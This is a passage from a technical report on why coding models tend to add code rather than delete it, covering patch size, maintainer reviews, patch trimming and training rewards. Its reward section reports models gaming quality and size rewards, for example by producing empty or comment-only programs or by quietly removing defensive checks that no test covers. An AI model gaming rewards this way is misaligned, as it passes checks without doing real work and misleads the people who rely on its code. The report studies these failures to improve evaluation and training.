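In the mathematics runs, the best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numerical constants as the seed, the program the search starts from. In the contest runs, both ratios were about 1.0.

Even the mathematics programs grew little for 100 iterations of editing, partly because most iterations were not part of the final program's ancestry. The median chain of parents from a run's final program back to its seed had only six steps in mathematics and four in the contests. Growth of 33% over six steps is about 5% per step. At that rate, 100 successive edits would have made the program more than 100 times as long as the seed. This estimate is rough because it combines two medians, but it shows how branching can limit growth that would compound in a single chain.

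The size of the seed probably explains part of the difference between the two kinds of task. The contest seeds were much larger, so the same addition changed the ratio less. A new 40-line phase makes a 120-line program 33% longer but a 1,000-line program only 4% longer. A program can therefore gain some code and still have a ratio near 1.0. A large seed may also contain components that a model would have to add to a small one, which leaves more tuning and less building to do.

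Other differences could matter just as much. The contests used C++ instead of Python, and contest judges limit running time, so an extra phase takes time away from the others. Some of the contest searches also achieved little. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of them on the contest's private tests, and in 12 the final program performed the same as the seed. If a search finds no improvement, its best program is still the seed and the ratio is 1.0. The measurements also cover only the best program at each point, so the rejected programs may have been longer.

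Growth also appears in other searches. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) plotted how programs changed from parent to child on three kinds of problem, including packing items into bins and finding short routes between cities. It measured size mainly in code tokens, the words and symbols that make up a program. Models tended to write more complex code as prompting continued, and in some cases the extra complexity hurt performance.

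How a search is set up can therefore matter as much as the model. Programs have the most room to grow when the seed program is short, the model can edit all of it, and the score doesn't depend on length. FunSearch limits growth by keeping most of the program fixed and favouring short candidates. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) steers the code more directly: the search selects a structural feature of the program and prompts the model to increase or decrease it.

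## What does the extra code cost, and when is adding the better edit?

Extra code gives reviewers more to read and may lead maintainers to reject patches that work, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of extra code separately from other factors. Adding code is the better edit when something depends on the old code, or when nobody can yet tell whether anything does.

### Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests

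METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers review 296 agent patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and weren't told which patches came from a model. They also reviewed 47 of the original developer patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47.

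METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model scores 50%. On this scale, maintainers' acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests.

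The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or contained poor-quality code. Only the last category could include needless additions, and it also covers breaches of a project's style and conventions. The study therefore doesn't show how many patches were rejected for containing too much code. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

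METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so neither explains the gap. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

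### What reviewers delete and restructure

Some agent-written code is removed during review. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked 12,343 functions and methods that agents had added in 1,664 merged pull requests to Python projects. Only 323 (2.6%) were removed before the merge. Most of the pull requests had no revisions. In those that did, 9.9% of the added functions and methods were removed.

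These figures are a poor measure of waste because reviewers may delete a good function when the plan changes, or leave a useless one in because they didn't look closely. There is also no comparable figure for humans.

The researchers also tested whether software could predict the deletions. Given only each function's code, GPT-4o identified 2.6% of the deleted functions. It predicted that one of these would be kept because it was readable and robust, but a well-written function can still be unnecessary, and its own code rarely shows whether the project needs it. A classifier that relied on features such as length caught 82.5% of the deletions, but only about one in 20 of the functions it flagged were later deleted.

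Restructuring before a merge is more common. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers made without it. Projects merged 475 of the agent-assisted ones, 214 of them after revisions. The revisions included refactoring in 58 pull requests, or 27.1% of the revised ones and 12% of all the merged agent-assisted ones. In one case, a reviewer moved duplicated start-up code into a shared module.

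Agent-assisted pull requests showed little sign of needing more work than human ones. They were about as likely to need revisions, and the amount of revision didn't differ significantly. They also took about as long to merge, with a median of 1.23 hours compared with 1.04 for the human pull requests. However, the researchers didn't count how often the human pull requests needed refactoring.

Agent-assisted pull requests gave reviewers more to read. The median one added 48 lines and deleted 7, while the median human one added 24 and deleted 8. Wang and colleagues argue that long patches are harder for people to verify. But the agent-assisted pull requests also included tests and documentation more often, so the extra lines weren't all waste.

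All three studies follow code only until it is merged, and much of the burden of extra code probably comes later. For example, ten independent guards in one function allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of conditions, and a maintainer who changes the function may have to work out which of them can occur.

### GitClear's figures on old code

Industry data suggest that developers are maintaining old code less. According to LeadDev (2026), GitClear and GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found that duplication rose by 81% while refactoring of legacy code fell by 74%. Code that catches errors without evaluating their cause rose by 47%. Such code resembles the Guard-and-Go patches, which catch an error from the old logic and return a default value.

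Both companies sell tools to software teams and may benefit from worries about code quality. The trends are also only correlations. AI use grew over those years, but the kinds of projects and developers in the data may have changed as well.

GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* lists one of its own studies, from January 2026, in which heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. GitClear notes that the higher productivity reflects who uses AI most.

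The share of changed code that is refactored can fall even if developers refactor as much as before. An earlier GitClear study found that the share of moved or refactored code fell from 25% in 2021 to less than 10%. Suppose a team refactors 250 of the 1,000 lines it changes in a month. If it later changes 3,000 lines a month and still refactors 250, the share falls from 25% to about 8%.

### Does removing code make an agent cheaper to run?

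Extra code could also burden the agents themselves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the same model each time. Between versions 0.4.1 and 0.5.0, the developers removed 817 lines of unused code from the agent's scaffold. Average token use per task fell 12.9%, from 517,000 to 450,000.

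This is weak evidence that the clean-up saved tokens, for several reasons:

- Elsewhere, the same paper gives 561,000 tokens for version 0.5.0, which would be an increase of 8.5%.
- The release also changed how the scaffold translates the model's requests to use tools. The paper reports that the share of solved tasks fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the agent may have been working differently.
- Token use often changed by much more than 12.9% between releases. In one case, it rose by 52% from one day's release to the next.
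- A model doesn't normally read its scaffold's source code. Removing unused lines saves tokens only if they affected what the model reads, such as its instructions or the descriptions of its tools, or how many steps it takes.

Across all the releases, those that deleted more code tended to use fewer tokens, but the correlation was modest (−0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1). The releases with the best and worst changes in token use did not differ significantly in how much code they had deleted. Releases with a larger share of refactoring tended to solve fewer tasks.

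The experiment also provides no evidence about the projects that agents work on. To test whether bloated projects make agents less efficient, researchers could give an agent the same issue in two copies of a project, one with the dead code removed.

### When adding is the better edit

To delete code safely, a programmer has to know that nothing needs it. Checking this may take a minute in a small program with one user, but it may be impossible in a public library, because the developers can't see most of the programs that call their functions. A Java library for reading JSON data, for example, may have to keep its old methods when its developers add new versions of them.

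Developers may also have promised to keep old behaviour. If a company has told customers that their software will work until the end of next year, the company has to keep the code that supports that software, even if a new design makes the code look redundant.

Large changes often require old and new code to coexist for a while. Suppose a company wants to replace the `name` column in its customer database with `first_name` and `last_name`, while several programs are using the database. A safe order is:

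1. Add the two new columns.
2. Change the programs so that they write to both the old column and the new ones.
3. Copy the existing names into the new columns.
4. Change the programs so that they read only the new columns.
5. Stop writing to the old column and delete it.

The first patch only adds code, and the second mostly adds code. Deleting `name` at this stage would break every program that still reads it, but a reviewer who saw only these two patches might mistake the additions for additive bias. They become bloat only if nobody carries out the last step.

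In an emergency, adding a guard can be the best first response. If a shop's payment page crashes for customers without a postcode, a two-line check can get it working tonight and is easy to undo. The team can redesign the address code next week, when it has time to test the change.

Sometimes nobody knows what a piece of code is for. The decision then depends on the cost of keeping it and the risk of removing it. Suppose an old branch costs a team ten minutes of reading a month, and deleting it has a 2% chance of causing a failure that takes 40 hours to repair. The expected cost of deletion is

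0.02 × 40 hours = 48 minutes

or about five months of reading. Deletion makes sense if the program will be in use for years, but not if the team plans to replace it in three months. If half an hour spent checking the logs would cut the risk to 0.2%, the expected cost, including the check, would fall to about 35 minutes.

### When models remove code that still does something

Models can also misjudge what is safe to remove. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which tests whether models can repair security flaws, describes a flaw in a program that caches the results of login checks. An attacker could get past the login with a specially made username and password. A model's patch removed the password from the key under which the program stores each result. The patch stopped the known attack and passed the security check, but it failed the ordinary tests because normal logins no longer worked. The cache could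 no longer distinguish two attempts that differed only in the password.

Those tests caught the mistake, but many projects have gaps in their tests. Goel and colleagues tried several ways of removing unneeded code from finished agent patches. When agents audited their own patches, about a third of the code they chose to remove was needed, and the deletions broke 1.8% of the patches that had resolved their issue. Most of the code that the methods wrongly removed implemented behaviour that neither the project's tests nor the agent's own tests covered. So if all tests still pass after a deletion, that is only limited evidence that the code was useless.

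### Judging a single edit

To decide whether an edit should keep an old code path, it helps to ask whether the path still handles any input, who depends on it, and what would show that it can be removed.

Suppose a program used to receive dates such as "03/04/2026", with the day first, and now also receives them as "2026-04-03". A model adds a guard for the new format and leaves the old path in place:

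```python
def read_date(text):
    if "-" in text:
        return date.fromisoformat(text)
    return read_old_date(text)
```

Whether the guard should stay depends on the program around it. The table compares a booking service that travel agencies connect to with a tool one company uses to plan its staff's shifts.

| Question | Booking service | Shift planner |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old path still serve any input? | Yes, 3% of last month's bookings | No, the only form now sends the new format, and the team has converted all saved files |
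| Who depends on it? | Agencies whose software the team can't change | Nobody, since no other code or outside program calls the function |
| What would show that it can go? | Three months without an old-format date, after an announced deadline | The team already has the evidence: the form's code, the converted files and a search for callers |

In the booking service, the guard should stay for now. The team can add a line that records each use of the old path, so that it will know when the path is no longer needed:

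```diff
 def read_date(text):
     if "-" in text:
         return date.fromisoformat(text)
+    log("old date format")
     return read_old_date(text)
```

In the shift planner, the guard and the old path should both go:

```diff
 def read_date(text):
-    if "-" in text:
-        return date.fromisoformat(text)
-    return read_old_date(text)
+    return date.fromisoformat(text)
```

The team can also delete `read_old_date` if nothing else calls it. If the team has missed an old file, the shorter function will stop with an error. The guarded version would accept the date, and if a colleague had typed "03/04/2026" to mean 4 March, it would put the shift on 3 April without warning.

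A coding agent can search a project for callers and read the form's code, but it often can't see the service's logs or know what the company has promised the agencies. If it can't answer the three questions, it can keep the old path and tell the maintainer what to check before removing it.

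## What makes models remove or restructure more?

Pointing out specific faults can make a model restructure more, and automatic trimming can remove some of the code an agent has added. But nobody seems to have shown that any remedy makes models delete more old code in ordinary bug fixes, where the request doesn't mention deletion. The remedies tried so far change the instructions, give the model feedback as it works, shorten the finished patch, or change the training.

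### Retesting techniques at equal cost

Many published techniques call the model several times per task but are compared with a single call, so some of the reported gains may come from the extra attempts. Kadam reviewed such techniques and retested ten of them on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls.

The main baseline is best-of-n. The model writes n separate solutions, and a program discards those that fail the task's example tests. From the rest, the program picks the solution with the fewest faults, as counted by tools that analyse source code without running it.

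The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, with four calls per task except in the first row. Cognitive complexity rises with branching and nesting.

| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Score from a model judge (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Instruction to write high-quality code, best of four | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
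| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Feedback from analysis tools | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

Only tool feedback and extra training consistently beat best-of-four, and they did so only on issue counts from analysis tools. On other measures, the trained models did about as well as best-of-four. The judge rated code written with tool feedback below the best-of-four code for all four models.

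Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including some that target speed or security. On their main goals, 51 did better than a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n. Even if none of the 66 were really better than best-of-n, one or two would appear to be by chance.

These results are only indirect evidence about additive bias, because many of the tasks ask for a new program and none of the measures counts deletions. A patch that leaves an obsolete branch in place could score well on every measure.

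### Instructions

Adding an instruction is the easiest remedy, but general requests for quality achieve little. With a single call, Kadam's quality instruction increased maintainability issues for all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines.

Prompts about code quality did more in SlopCodeBench. Orlanski and colleagues found that the prompts reduced initial verbosity by up to 35%, but didn't slow the decline in the quality of agents' code as a project went on. They also raised the cost of each stage by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

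Asking a model for a small patch may lead it to keep old code, because adding a guard is often a smaller change than removing that code. Luo and colleagues also report that such requests hardly reduce patch size.

### Feedback while the model works

Feedback gives the model a specific fault to fix. In Kadam's version, the model receives up to three findings per round from analysis tools, and a program keeps the revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings. The resulting code had 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than code from best-of-four. In the experiment with CodeScene's tool, similar feedback led an agent to split up far more functions.

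The feedback may distract agents from the task. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, 11 of the 13 models Kadam tested solved fewer tasks with tool feedback than in a single run. The difference was usually a few percentage points, but it was 8.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

Tool feedback is also poorly suited to catching Guard-and-Go. An analysis tool can report an unused variable or an overly long function. But the old logic behind a guard usually still runs for some inputs, and the tool can't determine from the source code that the program no longer needs it.

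### Trimming a finished patch

Delta debugging is an older method for finding which of many changes made a program fail. It can also shorten a patch by removing part of it, rerunning the tests and keeping the shorter version if they pass.

Suppose a user reports that the report-heading function turns "NASA budget" into "Nasa Budget" and crashes when a heading is missing. An agent's patch has four parts:

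```diff
+def has_acronym(text):                                  # part 1
+    return any(word.isupper() for word in text.split())
+
 def format_heading(text):
+    if text is None:                                    # part 2
+        return ""
     text = text.strip()
+    text = str(text)                                    # part 3
+    if has_acronym(text):                               # part 4
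+        return text
     text = text.title()
     return text
```

The only test checks "NASA budget". The tool tries each half of the patch, then each part alone, and then the whole patch with one part missing:

| Test run | Parts kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | Fails, because nothing calls the new function |
| 2 | 3, 4 | Fails, because the new function is missing |
| 3 to 6 | Each part alone | All four fail |
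| 7 | 2, 3, 4 | Fails, because the new function is missing |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | Passes, so part 2 goes |
| 9 | 1, 4 | Passes, so part 3 goes |

The tool stops here because parts 1 and 4 have each already failed alone. It has tested nine of the 16 possible combinations. For long patches, it can skip a much larger share. The method needs at most n² + 3n test runs for n parts, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). That is 460 runs for 20 parts, which have over a million combinations.

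The method guarantees only that removing any single remaining part would make the patch fail. It may miss two parts that can only be removed together, so the result isn't always the smallest patch that passes.

Part 3 was useless, because `strip` already returns text. But part 2 fixed the crash, and the tool removed it because no test covered a missing heading. The tool also can't delete `text = text.title()`, which the developer removed, because that line isn't part of the patch.

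### How well does trimming work?

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of an agent's work to reduce the number of test runs. The tool first tries undoing everything the agent wrote between one test run and the next, then all the edits to each file, and finally each edit alone.

TRIM removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines in repairs to Linux, depending on the scaffold. In one patch, only three of the 21 changed lines were necessary, and those three matched the developer's fix. On the scaffold where TRIM removed the most, ordinary delta debugging removed nearly as much (31.5%) but needed about 5,200 test runs, compared with TRIM's 2,600. Each test run took around half an hour.

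The tool also worked on patches that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. It removed 20% of the changed lines in existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still solved their task. Of those 327, the tool left 237 unchanged and made 18 identical to the developer's fix.

Goel and colleagues got worse results when they used tests to trim 2,495 patches, most of them written by newer models. Trimming with the agents' own tests and the project's existing ones removed 67% of the unneeded code, while agents that audited their own patches removed 36%. But over half of the code that trimming removed was needed, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved their task. This may be because the newer models' patches contained little unneeded code, so much of what the tool could cut without making a test fail was useful code that no test covered.

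The two studies also disagree about where unneeded code comes from. Mathai and colleagues attribute it to failed attempts that agents don't clean up. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded blocks of code to the steps that wrote them, and found that 83% came from writing the fix and only about 4% from exploring the project or reproducing the bug. Some of the disagreement may be about labels, since a failed attempt at a fix is still a fix step. But most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. When Goel and colleagues cut each run off at that point, the average share of needed code rose only from 70% to 71%.

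### A second model that rewrites the patch

A second model can write a new patch instead of only trimming the first model's, so it could replace a guard with the deletion that the first model avoided.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model, RECAP, to shorten other systems' patches. For many of its training examples, a stronger model padded a concise developer patch with needless wrappers, special cases and error handling. RECAP learned to turn the padded version back into the original. In a second stage, it learned to prefer the developer's patch to its own longer attempts.

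Across four repair systems, the average patch changed 242% more lines than the developer's patch without RECAP and 4% more with it. With RECAP, the systems solved the same number of tasks or up to 42 more. Prompting and the other methods tested also shortened patches, but they reduced the number of solved tasks by 49 to 217.

Some of this reduction probably came from removing leftover tests and scripts, which were common in patches from such systems. The figures don't show whether RECAP deleted more old code. Some of its training may discourage deletion, because 1,227 of the 5,540 examples pair two correct solutions and teach the model to prefer the one that keeps more of the original lines.

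Second agents without such training did poorly. Mathai and colleagues asked an agent running Gemini 3 Flash to minimise the Linux patches, and it removed only 2.1% to 13.4% of the changed lines. Between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, depending on the scaffold and the information it received. An attempt was invalid if, for example, the bug came back or the patch got longer.

### Rewards for clean or short code

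A training reward could change the edits models write in the first place. In Kadam's reinforcement-learning experiment, a solution earned the reward if it passed its tests and the analysis tools found no faults in it. After this training, code from the two Gemma models had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than their best-of-four code without the training.

Luo and colleagues describe another method, QiMeng-PRepair, which rewards models for making small repairs. They say that it is still limited to small models and single functions.

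The effect of a size penalty depends on what it counts. Suppose a model can fix a bug by deleting 30 obsolete lines or by adding a two-line guard. Both pass the tests and earn 1 point, minus 0.005 points per line:

| What the penalty counts | Reward for the deletion | Reward for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added plus lines deleted | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Lines added minus lines deleted | 1.15 | 0.99 |

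If the penalty counts every changed line, it teaches the model to add the guard. A penalty on net growth favours the deletion, but a model can also earn that reward by making code dense or removing useful checks. Take this function for delivery charges:

```python
def delivery_cost(weight):
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    if weight < 2:
        return 5
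    return 5 + 3 * (weight - 2)
```

A model could shrink it from six lines to one:

```python
def delivery_cost(w): return 5 + 3 * max(0, w - 2)
```

Using `max` is a reasonable simplification, but putting everything on one line and shortening the variable's name makes the function harder to read. The new version also charges 5 for a parcel with a negative weight, where the old one reported an error. If no test covers negative weights, the model earns the full reward for all of these changes.

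Kadam's review includes real examples of such gaming. In one study, a model trained only on a quality score produced programs that were empty or contained only comments. Requiring the code to pass tests prevents this, but it protects only the behaviour that the tests cover. Analysis tools don't reliably protect the rest. In an experiment on repeated revision, adding a static-analysis check raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%, because its rules didn't detect the model's removal of defensive code.

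### Do the remedies reveal the cause?

Rewarding clean code reduced the number of issues, but this doesn't prove that rewards based only on tests caused them, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. Similarly, training on deletion examples helped a small model, but this doesn't show that its original data had too few of them.

Trimming is the least useful for finding out why models add extra code, because it works the same way whether the cause is habit, training data or rewards. Feedback is more useful, because the experiments with CodeScene's tool and with exact line numbers both showed what models can do once they know where to edit.

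Models may leave old code in place because they don't consider removing it. A prompt reminding them that old code can be removed would test this explanation directly. The quality prompts tested by Kadam and by Orlanski and colleagues are more general, so their weak results don't rule it out.

The evidence on edit formats is a little more direct. Luo and colleagues compared 28 repair systems and found that output format made little difference to patch size. It should have made a clear difference if the effort of quoting old code caused most of the extra code. They linked larger patches to repeated revision and to giving the model more of the project's code. But patch size doesn't show whether a model deleted old code or added checks around it, so format could still affect that choice.
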